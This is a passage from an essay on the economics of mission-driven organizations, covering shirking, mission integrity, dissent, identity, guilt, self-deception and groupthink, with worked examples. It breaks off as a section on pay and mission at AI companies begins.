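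Associating a job with a good cause does not by itself remove the need for monitoring. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers and found that the share who shirked was 24% higher when the job offer included charitable giving by the employer. For example, if 25 in 100 workers would shirk without the charitable giving, 31 would shirk with it. In an earlier version of the study, with more than 3,000 workers, the increase was 20%.

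Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the earlier version. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance, so they could easily cheat by keeping the money and doing nothing, or by reporting that a readable image was unreadable. Some read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education program. Cheating rose most, by 30%, when the firm described the gift as made on the workers' behalf. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. In a further experiment, the firm paid for the donation by cutting wages. Moving 5% of the wage to charity raised cheating by 25%, and moving 29% raised it by 53%, although resentment at the lower wage could explain some of the increase.

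Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) surveyed full-time American workers and found that an employer's good works made them less likely to say they would lie to it, apparently because they would feel worse about lying. But stated intentions are weaker evidence than what List and Momeni's workers did when they already had the money.

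The donations also had little to do with the work. The workers had come to transcribe images for pay, and a badly transcribed image did no harm to UNICEF. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Hedblom, Hickman and List, reports a data-collection experiment in which a social mission attracted better workers, but there the work itself served the mission. Some staff counted broken windows and potholes in street photographs to help schools identify safe areas, and applicants knew the purpose before they took the job. If the employer will donate to charity however badly a worker performs, the donation gives her no such reason to work harder.

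An employer can therefore safely monitor workers less when they care about the result of the particular task that is hard to observe, and when they joined knowing what the work was for. A change of mission can remove both conditions. The mismatched procurement officers did worst on large contracts, where results depend more on an officer's own effort and judgment. A leader who changes the mission may need to supervise such work more closely, but staff who already doubt the leader's motives are likely to see closer supervision as a further sign of distrust.

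## Models in which staff hold leaders to the mission

After a change of president, mismatched procurement officers did worse work, which cost the government about 1% of the value of their contracts. Few leaders would abandon a policy to avoid a cost that small. But staff may have stronger ways to constrain a leader. An owner may have to give up some profit to get work that she can't enforce, or a biased leader may have to follow the evidence to persuade skeptical subordinates. Economists have described three such mechanisms, and each works only with a certain kind of employee or job. Staff can also pressure a leader more openly, by resigning or complaining.

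### Donated effort and the owner's claim on profit

Employees can donate effort as well as pay, by working harder than anyone could make them work. Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, set out conditions under which a government bureaucracy gets more of this effort than a profit-seeking firm would. A nurse who cares about patients wants the ward to run well, whoever does the work. If an owner profits from the ward and the nurse slacks, the owner will step in or pay somebody else to keep it running. The nurse's extra effort then makes no difference to the patients. This argument doesn't require staff to resent a rich owner. Francois later wrote in *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services* that concern for a service motivates effort only if workers believe that their effort ultimately affects the service.

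*Thanks for Nothing* builds a small model of this and suggests a research project as an example. The figures here are illustrative. If the project succeeds, the head of a laboratory receives $20,000, and she values the success itself at a further $5,000. Her assistant also values success at $5,000, and the work costs him $10,000 in effort. If he shirks, she can still rescue the project at a cost to her of $22,000. She cannot write effort into his contract, so she pays a flat wage high enough that he would not want to lose the job, and fires him if he shirks. An assistant who cared nothing for the project would need a wage of $20,000.

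While the head keeps all the profit, success is worth $25,000 to her, so she would rescue a failing project. The assistant knows this, so he expects to see the project succeed this year even if he does nothing. His concern for it is therefore a benefit of the job, like a pleasant office, that he enjoys for as long as he is employed, however little he does. It lowers the wage he needs by $5,000, to $15,000.

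If the head adopts a nonprofit rule that leaves her only $17,000 of the money, success is worth $22,000 to her. That is no more than the rescue costs, so she would let the project fail if the assistant didn't work. The assistant values success at $5,000 and can no longer get it without working, so the effort in effect costs him $5,000 instead of $10,000. The wage he needs falls by half, to $10,000. The head has given up $3,000 in profit and saved $5,000 in wages.

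The head keeps a share α of the profit π, values success at θ<sub>M</sub>, and can rescue the project at cost c. She gains nothing from a rescue once α falls to (c − θ<sub>M</sub>)/π, which is 85% here. If the assistant's effort cost is 1 and an indifferent assistant needs a wage of A, an assistant with motivation θ needs A − θ if the head would rescue the project and A(1 − θ) if she wouldn't. An owner who wants donated effort therefore has a selfish reason to limit her own share of the profit, even if nobody complains or resigns.

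But the mechanism is fragile. If the head could instantly hire an equally keen assistant at the same wage, she would never let the project fail, and the first assistant's effort would stop mattering. The same happens if she cares enough about the project to rescue it without any profit. The rule also doesn't help if she can repeal it later, because the assistant will expect her to do so and rescue the project. Higher profits also make the rule less attractive to her. If success brought in $24,000 instead of $20,000, she would have to give up $7,000 to save $5,000, and she would do better as an ordinary owner.

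The staff don't gain from this arrangement, since the assistant does the same work for $5,000 less, and workers in this model never prefer the nonprofit. The restraint on profit lasts only if motivated staff are plentiful enough that employers needn't compete for them, but take long enough to replace that a shirker would do damage. The head's promise to stand aside can also be wasteful, because she won't rescue projects that fail through bad luck despite honest work.

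### Mission integrity

A limit on profit applies even when the commercial choice is the better one. In *Profit with purpose?*, Besley and Ghatak (2017) studied organizations that pursue both profit and a social purpose, where the right balance differs from one decision to the next. The people who appoint a manager can see what she did, but only she knows whether the circumstances justified it. Besley and Ghatak call this the mission-integrity problem.

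Ghatak reduces the problem to two situations and two actions. One of his examples is the choice between a standard technology and a cleaner, more expensive one. In a hypothetical chemical plant, some batches leave a toxic residue and others a mild one, and only the manager can tell which is which. The figures are in thousands of dollars per batch.

| | Toxic batch | Mild batch |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleaner process** | Profit 40, social benefit 90 (total 130) | Profit 40, social benefit 20 (total 60) |
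| **Standard process** | Profit 100, social benefit 0 (total 100) | Profit 100, social benefit 0 (total 100) |

The cleaner process is worth using only when a batch is toxic. Ordering the manager to use it for toxic batches achieves nothing, because a manager who wants profit can use the standard process every time and report that the batch was mild.

A fixed rule avoids the need to trust the manager. A nonprofit can require the cleaner process for every batch, and a profit-maximizing company can require the standard one. If half the batches are toxic, the average total is 95 under the nonprofit's rule and 100 under the company's, but it would be 115 if a manager matched the process to each batch. If 70% are toxic, the nonprofit's rule does better than the company's, by 109 to 100, but matching the process to each batch would produce 121.

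Besley and Ghatak's solution is to pick a manager who wants to make the right decision. Suppose she keeps 10% of the plant's profit and values each dollar of social benefit at 10 cents. Using the cleaner process costs her $6,000 in profit share. It gives her satisfaction worth $9,000 for a toxic batch but only $2,000 for a mild one, so she correctly uses it only for the toxic batch, without a rule or an inspector. Ghatak remarks that the ban on distributing profits is essential only if managers are self-interested.

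A manager can also care too much. A manager who valued social benefit at 40 cents on the dollar would get $8,000 of satisfaction from cleaning up a mild batch, so she would use the cleaner process every time and report that every batch was toxic. The plant would do no better with her than under the rigid nonprofit rule. With a 10% profit share, only managers who value social benefit at between about 7 and 30 cents on the dollar make both choices correctly.

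That range depends on the manager's pay. If the plant doubles her profit share to 20%, the cleaner process costs her $12,000, and the manager who cares at 10 cents on the dollar stops using it even for toxic batches, though she cares as much as before. An organization that gives its managers a larger share of profit therefore needs more motivated managers to get the same decisions.

Choosing managers this way works only if the people who choose can recognize motivation. Once a manager is in the job, owners can infer little about her motivation from a single decision. They can infer more from a long record. If they know that about half of all batches are toxic, for example, they have reason to doubt the motivation of a manager who used the standard process for 38 of the last 40. But owners seldom know how often the social choice would have been right.

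In Besley and Ghatak's model, only the manager sees the true situation, but in a real plant other employees might see it too, such as the chemists who test the residue. If they care about the mission, they can report a manager whose excuses are false. The legal scholars Robert Katz and Antony Page use the term "mission-sympathetic parties" for people whom an organization appoints to balance commercial and social aims. Well-informed staff might do part of that job without being appointed.

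The evidence Ghatak cites suggests that legal form alone does not reliably keep an organization to its mission. Mark Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals in California shifted toward more profitable, less needy patients after a reform of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Other studies found that microfinance lenders moved away from the poorest borrowers as they became more commercial. However, nonprofit nursing homes seem to provide better care in ways that are hard to measure, as one would expect if their staff cared about the residents.

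### Staff who disagree with the leader

Choosing people who share the mission has a drawback that neither of these models includes. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) modeled an organization with a decision maker, who picks a project, and an implementer, who carries it out. The decision maker has information about which project is better, and the implementer may have none. Both also like some projects more than others for their own sake. The implementer works harder on a project that he expects to succeed, so he tries to infer the decision maker's evidence from her choice. If he thinks she would have picked the same project whatever the evidence, he learns nothing from her choice.

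An example simpler than their model shows how this can discipline her. A charity's director must choose between wells and clinics for a district. Only one of them suits the district, each is equally likely to be the right one, and a survey identifies it correctly 60% of the time. The director values a successful well project at 1.5 and a successful clinic project at 1. A field officer does the work, and he values success at 0.6 if the project is the type he prefers and 0.4 if it is the other. The right project succeeds with a probability equal to his effort, and the wrong one always fails. With the same cost of effort as in Besley and Ghatak's model, he sets his effort equal to the value he puts on success times the chance that the project is the right one.

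Suppose the survey points to clinics, but the director and the officer both favor wells. If he trusted her to follow the survey, he would give an effort of 0.36 to wells and 0.24 to clinics. Her expected payoff would be 0.4 × 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.216 from wells and 0.6 × 0.24 × 1 = 0.144 from clinics, so she would ignore the survey and order wells. He can work this out, so he learns from an order for wells only that she likes them. His effort on wells falls to 0.30, but she still orders them.

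If the officer favors clinics, his efforts switch to 0.24 for wells and 0.36 for clinics. Wells would now bring her 0.144 and clinics 0.216, so she follows the survey. When the survey points to wells, she orders them, and he believes she has a reason.

| | Officer favors wells, like the director | Officer favors clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Director's choice | Always wells | Whatever the survey favors |
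| Officer's effort | 0.30 | 0.24 on wells, 0.36 on clinics |
| Chance of success | 15% | 18% |
| Director's payoff | 0.225 | 0.216 |

The project succeeds more often with the officer who disagrees with the director, but the director is slightly better off with the one who agrees. A director in charge of hiring would therefore choose the officer who agrees, even though a board that values wells and clinics equally would prefer the other.

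Dissent also has a drawback in the model by Landier and colleagues, because people put less effort into projects they dislike. Suppose everyone already knows that wells suit 70% of districts. Even when a survey favors clinics, wells still have a 61% chance of being the right choice, so the director should always order wells, and does. The chance of success is then 29% with the officer who likes wells and 20% with the one who doesn't. Disagreement is worth the lost effort when the leader has information that ought to change her mind. The procurement study measured the cost of such disagreement in government, but it didn't measure whether skeptical officials had led presidents to make better decisions.

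This kind of discipline requires staff whose preferences differ from their leader's, and mission matching screens them out. The more successfully an organization recruits people who share its leader's preferences, the less the leader has to justify decisions to them. An organization might keep some of the benefit by hiring people who want the same results but disagree about how to get them. For example, a charity trying to reduce child deaths from cholera could employ some people who favor digging wells and others who favor building clinics.

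Some evidence comes from companies. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) classed a top executive as independent if he or she had joined the firm before the current chief executive took office. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives had more managerial slack and lower profits, but other things could produce this correlation. Long-serving chief executives will have fewer colleagues who predate them and may also have grown complacent, and good executives may leave a badly run firm. If independence does help, the benefit fades as executives are replaced. At a firm where a fifth of the top team leaves each year, about half of the executives who predate the chief executive will have gone after three years, and the chief executive will probably have had a say in choosing their successors.

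### Leaving and speaking up

These three mechanisms work through quiet adjustments of effort, wages and appointments. The economist Albert Hirschman described more visible responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that members of a declining organization can either leave (exit) or complain (voice), and that easy exit can weaken voice. He had been puzzled that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about service had switched to trucks and stopped complaining to the railways, which could count on public money and hardly missed the revenue.

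An employee's departure likewise hurts the employer only if she is hard to replace. In the earlier school example with good outside options, a head who loses a matched teacher but immediately finds another loses nothing. If only mismatched teachers are available, the school's payoff halves, from 0.200 to 0.100. A departure also removes a critic. If ten of 50 employees object to a new policy strongly enough to say so, and six of them leave, the leader faces four critics instead of ten at the next decision, along with six newcomers who took the job knowing about the policy.

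Whether devotion to a mission makes an employee slower to quit depends on what she cares about. In Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model, she receives the payoff θ only while she works for the organization, so she has no stake in it after she quits. Francois's *Making a Difference* (2013) assumes instead that people care about the result no matter who produces it. His example is the head of a university department. Few professors want the post, and most would happily leave it to a capable colleague, but a reluctant professor may volunteer when someone with selfish motives seems likely to get it.

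The same reasoning can keep a person in a job. Suppose a safety inspector could gain $10,000 a year by leaving, and having a careful inspector in her post is worth $30,000 a year to her. She will leave if her successor is certain to be as careful as she is, but she will stay if the chance of a careless one is more than one in three. Mission drift makes a careless successor more likely, so it can strengthen her reason for staying even as it makes the job more unpleasant. Hirschman recognized the danger that people who believe they are preventing something worse can put off leaving for far too long.

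Francois shows that if close supervision lets an employer guarantee good work from whoever holds a post, people who care about the result have less reason to make sacrifices to take it, because others will do just as well. Perfect performance pay can even reduce expected output, because committed people who applied for fear that the post would go to someone worse no longer have that reason. By the same logic, if a regulator guaranteed careful inspections, the inspector would be free to take the better-paid job.

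People who stay because they care about the result have more reason to speak up than people who stay for the salary. But a leader who is sure they will never leave can safely ignore them, and Hirschman thought that voice worked best when backed by a believable threat of exit. The organization's rules also change what members gain or risk by expressing dissent, as Argyres and Mui show using game theory in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*. In their model, well-designed rules help the organization learn from its critics while limiting how far members can use dissent for their own ends. Leaders usually write those rules, so a leader who doesn't want to hear objections can make it risky to raise them.

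Employees have more power over a leader if they can coordinate. Suppose a change is worth $300,000 to a leader and each resignation would cost her $20,000. If one employee resigns in protest, or even ten, they give up jobs they like and the leader still goes ahead. If sixteen make a believable threat to resign, she drops the plan because losing them would cost $320,000, and nobody has to leave. Each of the sixteen will hesitate to go first, so a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed is safer than resigning alone. But because signing carries so little risk, the leader may suspect that the signatories don't mean it. However, sixteen departures at once may cost more than sixteen times one departure, because fewer people remain to train the replacements.

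### Conditions for discipline

Staff are most likely to discipline a leader when four conditions hold.

1. They can observe drift while they still have something to withhold. A leader can avoid a reaction by moving in small steps, as the campaign experiment suggested, or by dividing the work so that nobody sees enough of it to notice.
2. They are hard to replace, including with people who prefer the new mission. A rare skill gives little protection if the change of course itself attracts new applicants who have that skill.
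3. They can act together. They need to be able to talk to one another and to agree on which changes are unacceptable, preferably before one occurs.
4. They care about the mission more than about the employer's success. An employee with $500,000 in company shares gains $50,000 from a change that raises the share price by 10%. If the damage to the mission is worth $20,000 to her, she is better off with the change. With $100,000 in shares she would be worse off by $10,000, and would have reason to oppose it.

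These conditions are hard to satisfy together. People who are hard to replace can demand high pay, and if the employer pays them in shares, they may come to care more about its success than about its mission. Agreement among staff helps them organize against a leader who abandons the mission. But if they also agree with the leader, she no longer needs evidence to win their effort, and they may follow her in pursuing the mission in a mistaken way.

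## Models in which attached staff are easier to steer

To discipline a leader, staff need to know what they want from the organization and be able to tell when she departs from it. A leader may be able to weaken both conditions, because employers can shape what staff care about, and staff can come to believe whatever makes their jobs easier to live with. Economists have modeled both processes, using soldiers, factory workers and bankers as examples more often than charity workers.

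### Turning outsiders into insiders

On their first day at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, new cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut and repeat a set greeting to an older cadet until they get it exactly right. In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, Akerlof and Kranton (2005) point out that standard economics cannot explain this, because it treats people's preferences as fixed and the Army is trying to change them.

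In Akerlof and Kranton's model a worker thinks of herself as either an insider or an outsider. An insider feels bad if she does less than her best for the firm. An outsider feels bad if she does more than the minimum. Her well-being is:

U = ln y − e + I − t|e* − e|

Here y is her income and e is her effort. I is the satisfaction she gets from belonging to her group, e* is the effort the group considers ideal, and t is how much it bothers her to depart from that ideal. The logarithm means she dislikes variable pay, so an employer who ties her pay to results must pay her more on average.

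As an illustration, suppose high effort has a disutility of 0.2 for the worker, equivalent to about an 18% pay cut, and low effort has none. The project succeeds 80% of the time with high effort and 40% with low. She could earn $100,000 elsewhere without exerting herself, t is 0.5, and I is zero. The employer cannot see her effort, so it pays her more when the project succeeds.

| | Pay after failure | Pay after success | Average pay |
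|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | $100,000 | $128,400 | $122,700 |
| Outsider | $74,100 | $156,800 | $140,300 |

The employer would gain by turning an outsider into an insider if doing so cost less than $17,600 a year. If she also took pride in belonging, so that I was above zero, her pay could be lower still. Akerlof and Kranton expect employers to make this investment when loyalty is cheap to instill, effort is hard to observe and the organization depends on exertion at critical moments. Armies fit this description well because recruits have often chosen to join, live apart from civilians and find it hard to quit, and nobody can measure their effort in battle.

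An insider's ideal is to act in the organization's interests, and in practice its leaders say what those are. An Air Force guide that Akerlof and Kranton quote tells officers that to lose faith in the system "is to place self before service". Unlike the motivation (θ) in Besley and Ghatak's model, this kind of loyalty can survive a change of mission. A teacher who thinks of herself above all as a member of her school may work just as hard after the head changes the curriculum.

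Many workers report feeling like insiders. In a 1991 American survey, 78% agreed that their values were similar to their organization's, and 90% said they were proud to work there. Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that the cause can't be determined from these answers. Firms may have shaped their workers' values, workers may have chosen firms that already shared them, or workers may have adopted the firm's values to feel more comfortable.

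However, an employer cannot fully control whom its workers become loyal to. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, strict supervision makes workers see themselves as outsiders, while lax supervision lets them identify with their immediate colleagues, who may have their own idea of a fair day's work. In a later paper, Akerlof and Kranton show that a firm may still profit from lax supervision, because workers loyal to their group can cost less per unit of effort than workers hostile to the firm. But a close group can also resist management together.

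People who adopt an ideal may also mind when others fall short of it, and Akerlof and Kranton note that they sometimes retaliate. So a leader who spends years teaching staff that the organization always tells the truth gives them a standard for judging her statements.

### Inspiration and guilt

Becoming an insider may not make a job more pleasant. *Motivational investments and financial incentives* (Ghatak and Wahhaj, 2025) distinguishes two ways employers can spend money on motivation. "Inspiration" lowers the cost of effort, as a good mentor might. "Guilt" makes people feel worse when they put in less effort than they think they should. Both make people work harder, but inspiration makes the job more attractive and guilt makes it less attractive.

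With a bonus b for success, the worker's effort under each is:

- **Inspiration:** e = ib, where i is the strength of the inspiration and equals 1 if the employer does nothing.
- **Guilt:** e = (b + gn)/(1 + g), where n is the proper level of effort and g is the strength of the guilt.

For example, a school values success at $60,000, and its teacher cares only about money and her own comfort. The proper level of effort is 0.6, g is 0.2 and i is 1.2. The school's payoffs below exclude what it spends on motivating her.

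| | Bonus | Effort | School's payoff | Teacher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor outside option** | | | | |
| Neither | $30,000 | 0.30 | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| Guilt | $24,000 | 0.30 | $10,800 | $1,800 |
| Inspiration | $30,000 | 0.36 | $10,800 | $5,400 |
| **Outside option worth $8,000** | | | | |
| Neither | $40,000 | 0.40 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Guilt | $40,800 | 0.44 | $8,500 | $8,000 |
| Inspiration | $36,500 | 0.44 | $10,300 | $8,000 |

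If the teacher has nowhere better to go, guilt lets the school cut her bonus by $6,000 and get the same effort, and she loses more than half of her payoff. If she has a good alternative, she would leave under those terms, so the school must pay her slightly more to put up with the guilt. Inspiration, by contrast, lets the school cut the bonus by $3,500, because she likes the job more and will accept less money for it.

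Ghatak and Wahhaj therefore predict that employers will rely less on guilt and more on inspiration as workers' alternatives improve. They cite Amazon's warehouses, where handheld scanners track how fast people work. In a recent survey, 41% of its American warehouse workers said they felt pressured to work faster most or all of the time. Yet in December 2021, when Amazon was struggling to fill jobs, workers told the *Washington Post* that it had eased its reprimands for missing targets. Ghatak and Wahhaj recognize that the threat of dismissal could explain much of this without any guilt. They also found roughly the predicted pattern in a survey of more than 10,000 organizations in 20 countries, but several of the associations were too weak to rule out chance.

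Staff with many job offers are thus more likely to meet inspiring leaders than reproachful ones. They also have some protection if the inspiration fades, because their employer would have to pay more to keep them. In the example, the school would have to raise the teacher's bonus from $36,500 to $40,000, and would get less work in return. An employer that has replaced pay with enthusiasm needs to maintain that enthusiasm, which it can do either by keeping the mission intact or by persuading staff that it is intact.

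### Comfortable beliefs

Staff may do some of the persuading themselves. In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens applied the theory of cognitive dissonance to people in dangerous jobs. The theory holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with their choices. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, workers take a hazardous job for its higher wage, later convince themselves that it isn't hazardous, and then decline to buy safety equipment that would protect them.

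Workers in this model weigh the relief from fear that a comfortable belief gives them against the bad decision it may cause later. Suppose a worker in a chemical plant would lose $600 a year in peace of mind if she acknowledged the danger. For five years she can do nothing about it, so believing the plant is safe spares her $3,000 of worry. Then a $1,000 mask comes on sale that would prevent an accident with an expected cost of $3,000. Because she believes the plant is safe, she doesn't buy the mask and loses $2,000, but she is still $1,000 better off overall. If the mask had come on sale after two years, the belief would have spared her only $1,200 of worry, less than the $2,000 loss, and she would have done better to acknowledge the danger.

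A rule that made everyone wear a mask would spare the worker both the worry and the accident, even though she would see no need for it. Akerlof and Dickens used this argument to defend safety legislation.

The same trade-off applies to someone who suspects that her employer's work will hurt other people. Suppose she would value stopping a harmful product at $500,000, but her objection has only one chance in 100 of stopping it. Facing the facts is then worth $5,000 to her. If working on the product with a bad conscience would cost her $8,000, she is better off believing that the product is fine. If her objection had one chance in 20, facing the facts would be worth $25,000, which is more than the bad conscience would cost her. People with little influence over a decision therefore have the most reason to convince themselves that it is harmless. This fits the National Academies' remark that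 people prefer not to acknowledge dangers they believe they cannot avoid.

Earlier choices can make later ones easier to justify. In a theoretical paper on cognitive dissonance, Yang (2025) notes that people who agree to a small favor become more likely to agree to a larger one. Similarly, an employee who has defended a minor compromise may find it awkward to object to a major one later, because objecting would cast doubt on what she said before. A series of small changes could therefore shift people's standards as well as escape their notice.

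The evidence from dangerous jobs is mixed. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?*, review studies in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of unfamiliar or notorious ones. In another survey, 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms associated risk more with disasters than with their daily work. Workers may have underestimated familiar dangers simply because they had got used to them, and a wish to feel safe would not explain why they overestimated other risks. Seabury and colleagues also mention studies in which workers judged their risks fairly accurately.

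Employees may know more than an outsider who suspects them of self-deception. According to *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi had found that workers in riskier industries perceived more risk, and that those who perceived it earned more. Many took jobs without fully understanding the dangers, learned about them at work and quit if the wage wasn't worth it. This is almost the reverse of Akerlof and Dickens's account, but both could be true of the same plant, since the people who learn and quit leave behind those who think it safe. Plant workers can learn from burns and near misses, though, while someone whose work might cause harm years later, to people she will never meet, has no such experience to learn from.

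### How denial spreads among colleagues

In the models so far, each worker deceives herself alone. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) shows why colleagues can make denial more tempting rather than correct it. In his model, everyone in an organization sees the same news about a shared project. Each person can accept bad news and stop working on the project, or explain it away and carry on. People care about the final result, but until it arrives they also live with their expectations, which may be pleasant or frightening.

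This example uses his equations with invented figures. There is a 90% chance that the news about a company's main product is good. If everyone carries on, each employee gains $100,000 when the news is good and loses $80,000 when it is bad. Four-fifths of these sums depend on what colleagues do and a fifth on the employee's own work, which costs her $9,000 in effort. Anticipating a gain or loss affects her a fifth as much as the gain or loss itself.

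The news is bad. The table gives an employee's payoff, including her feelings in the meantime.

| | She accepts the news | She denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Colleagues deny it | −$76,800 | −$72,600 |

If her colleagues accept the news, everyone stops and nobody loses anything, so she has no reason to pretend. If they are in denial, their work will cost her $64,000 whatever she does. Accepting the news then means dreading that loss, which is as bad for her as losing another $12,800. If she joins them in denial, she adds $9,000 in effort and $16,000 in losses, but in the meantime she expects a gain of $82,000, and looking forward to it is worth $16,400 to her. (She expects $82,000 rather than $100,000 because she knows that people at her company, herself included, tend to ignore bad news.) Denial is less painful because it leaves her $72,600 worse off in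 total, compared with $76,800 if she accepts the news.

The same people could therefore form a realistic company or a deluded one. For both cultures to be able to sustain themselves, Bénabou requires that:

(1 − q)(G − L) < k(−L)

G is each person's payoff if everyone carries on after good news, L is the payoff if everyone carries on after bad news, q is the chance of good news, and k is the share of the payoff that depends on colleagues. The right-hand side is the loss a person suffers from her colleagues' denial, which she can ignore only by joining them in it. In the example, the right-hand side is $64,000 and the left is $18,000. People must also care moderately about their hopes and fears, since everyone faces the facts if they care very little and denies them if they care a great deal.

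L has to be negative, meaning that carrying on after bad news must do harm. By contrast, if a sales team ignores signs of a mild recession and keeps selling, each member benefits from the others' optimism, which makes the news less frightening and easier to accept. Bénabou calls this useful optimism group morale. He warns that a can-do spirit that helps a young organization can become dangerous once the organization has grown and taken on projects that could go badly wrong.

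A stake in the organization's success makes denial more likely. If the employee in the example held half as many shares, halving her gains and losses, she would lose $38,400 by accepting the news among colleagues in denial and $40,800 by joining them, so she would accept it. A larger stake gives her more to dread but doesn't change how much effort she wastes by carrying on. Shares can therefore affect what an employee believes about a change of course, as well as giving her a financial reason to support it.

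Bénabou notes that Enron's staff held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have sold at nearly any point before the company collapsed, but most never did. Inertia might explain that. He also cites a study of the housing bubble, which is more convincing because it looked at people who took new risks with their own money. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. The managers seem to have believed what their employers were telling investors.

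In this model, staff may lose their jobs if a chief executive ignores warnings, whereas she loses little if some of them are too optimistic. Her denial therefore gives them a strong reason to ignore the warnings too, while theirs hardly affects her. Bénabou shows that staff will in effect adopt their leader's view of reality, whether realistic or deluded, without being ordered to.

Once a group is in denial, its members may not want to hear from anyone who disagrees. Bénabou argues that organizations should therefore protect whistleblowers and appoint devil's advocates before denial sets in. Staff who expect bad news to resurface anyway gain less from suppressing it.

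In the example, the news is good nine times out of ten, so staff who always believe in their product are right nine times out of ten. But an outsider learns nothing from their confidence, because they would be just as confident the tenth time. Staff at a realistic company are equally confident when the news is good but not when it is bad, so their confidence is informative. An outsider can tell the two kinds of company apart only by looking for occasions when bad news arrived and staff acted on it.

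### The benefits and costs of agreement

People can also share a belief because the organization hired them for it. Bénabou summarizes a 2005 model by Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already think as they do, and who are therefore easier to motivate and coordinate. In *Culture Clash* (2010), Van den Steen argues that when people in an organization share beliefs, leaders delegate more and monitor less, and staff coordinate faster and put more effort into plans they believe in. But the organization also experiments less and gathers less information.

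An example shows how the same agreement can have both effects. A director is 90% sure that the first of two methods is right. The right method is worth $100,000 with full effort, and the wrong one is worth nothing. She could settle the question with a $15,000 trial.

| | Expected value without a trial | Expected value with a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Her deputy agrees with her | $90,000 | $85,000 |
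| Her deputy disagrees and gives half the effort | $45,000 | $85,000 |

The director pays for a trial only if her deputy disagrees with her, because she expects the result to persuade him. If he already agrees, both think a trial would waste money, so they work hard at an untested method that is wrong one time in ten.

Whether the agreement is harmful depends on how accurate the shared belief is. If the first method really has a 90% chance of being right, the like-minded pair do better than the pair who argue ($90,000 against $85,000). If the true chance is 60%, they do worse ($60,000 against $85,000). The like-minded pair can't tell which case they are in, because they feel 90% sure in both.

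Shared beliefs can also make it easier to speak honestly. In Van den Steen's model, people who agree communicate more and spend less effort trying to influence one another's decisions. An engineer can report a fault to a manager with the same aims without fearing that the manager will use it to kill the project, and the manager has no reason to suspect a hidden motive. A like-minded organization may therefore be better than a divided one at reporting problems that someone has noticed, but worse at looking for problems that everyone assumes aren't there.

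### Asking more of people who love their work

A leader who believes that her staff love their work may feel entitled to ask more of them. In *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation* (2020), the psychologist Jae Yun Kim and colleagues asked people to judge how managers treated workers. Participants thought it more acceptable to ask for unpaid overtime, or for demeaning tasks outside the job description, if they believed the worker was passionate about the job. They assumed that a passionate worker would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward. They also attributed more passion to workers whom an employer had exploited. Participants were mostly judging workers in written descriptions, so the results are better evidence of what people would excuse than of what real managers demand.

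A study of zookeepers found that devotion exposed them to such demands but also made them harder to please. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), the organizational researchers Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed nearly a thousand. Those who felt called to care for animals found their work more meaningful and identified more strongly with their occupation. They were also more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, which managers could exploit. But they held their zoo to a higher standard than their colleagues did, and watched for signs that management was neglecting its duty to the animals.

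The zookeepers felt called to the animals and to their occupation more than to a particular zoo. They also saw the animals every day and knew from their training what good care looked like, so a director who cut the budget for veterinary visits could not easily persuade them that the elephants were better off. Many employees who feel just as strongly about a mission have no comparable way to check whether their organization is serving it.

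### Conditions for steering

A vague mission gives a leader more room to change course than a specific one. If a charity promises to vaccinate every child in a district by June, staff will know in July whether it has done so. If it promises only to improve children's lives, its director can move from vaccines to school computers and describe the change as progress. Staff who joined because of the vaccines may still object, but to show that she has abandoned the mission, they will first have to argue about what it means.

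Steering is easier still if staff rely on the leader to interpret the mission. She may know things they don't, for instance about donors or competitors, so deferring to her can be sensible. The danger is that a flexible enough argument can justify opposite decisions. For example, the claim that a safety-minded company must stay ahead of less careful rivals could support either releasing a product early or holding it back for more work. To tell whether the evidence or the leader persuaded staff, one would have to ask whether they would have accepted the opposite decision from her just as readily.

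Equity gives staff a financial reason to accept her interpretation, and in Bénabou's model it also makes the alternative more painful to believe. This effect should be strongest for people who cannot yet sell their shares, because they cannot reduce their stake before facing the facts. It should be weaker for people who have already sold enough to be comfortable.

When doubters leave, the remaining agreement looks like the result of persuasion. Suppose 40 of an organization's 100 employees oppose a change of course, half of them leave, and the leader replaces those 20 with people who like the change. Support rises from 60% to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. A newcomer with private doubts will see four supporters for every critic. The leader may sincerely conclude that experience has proved her right, and be bolder about the next change.

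## Pay and mission in hiring at AI companies, 2015 to 2026

How far an AI company's leaders can change course without losing staff depends partly on how much those staff would give up by leaving. If they took a large pay cut for the mission, they resemble the nurse on $55,000 and have little reason to stay once the mission drifts. That pay cut, or discount, is the difference between their pay and what they could earn from an employer they cared nothing about, so a company can pay its researchers millions and still pay them less than a rival would.

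### OpenAI's first hires

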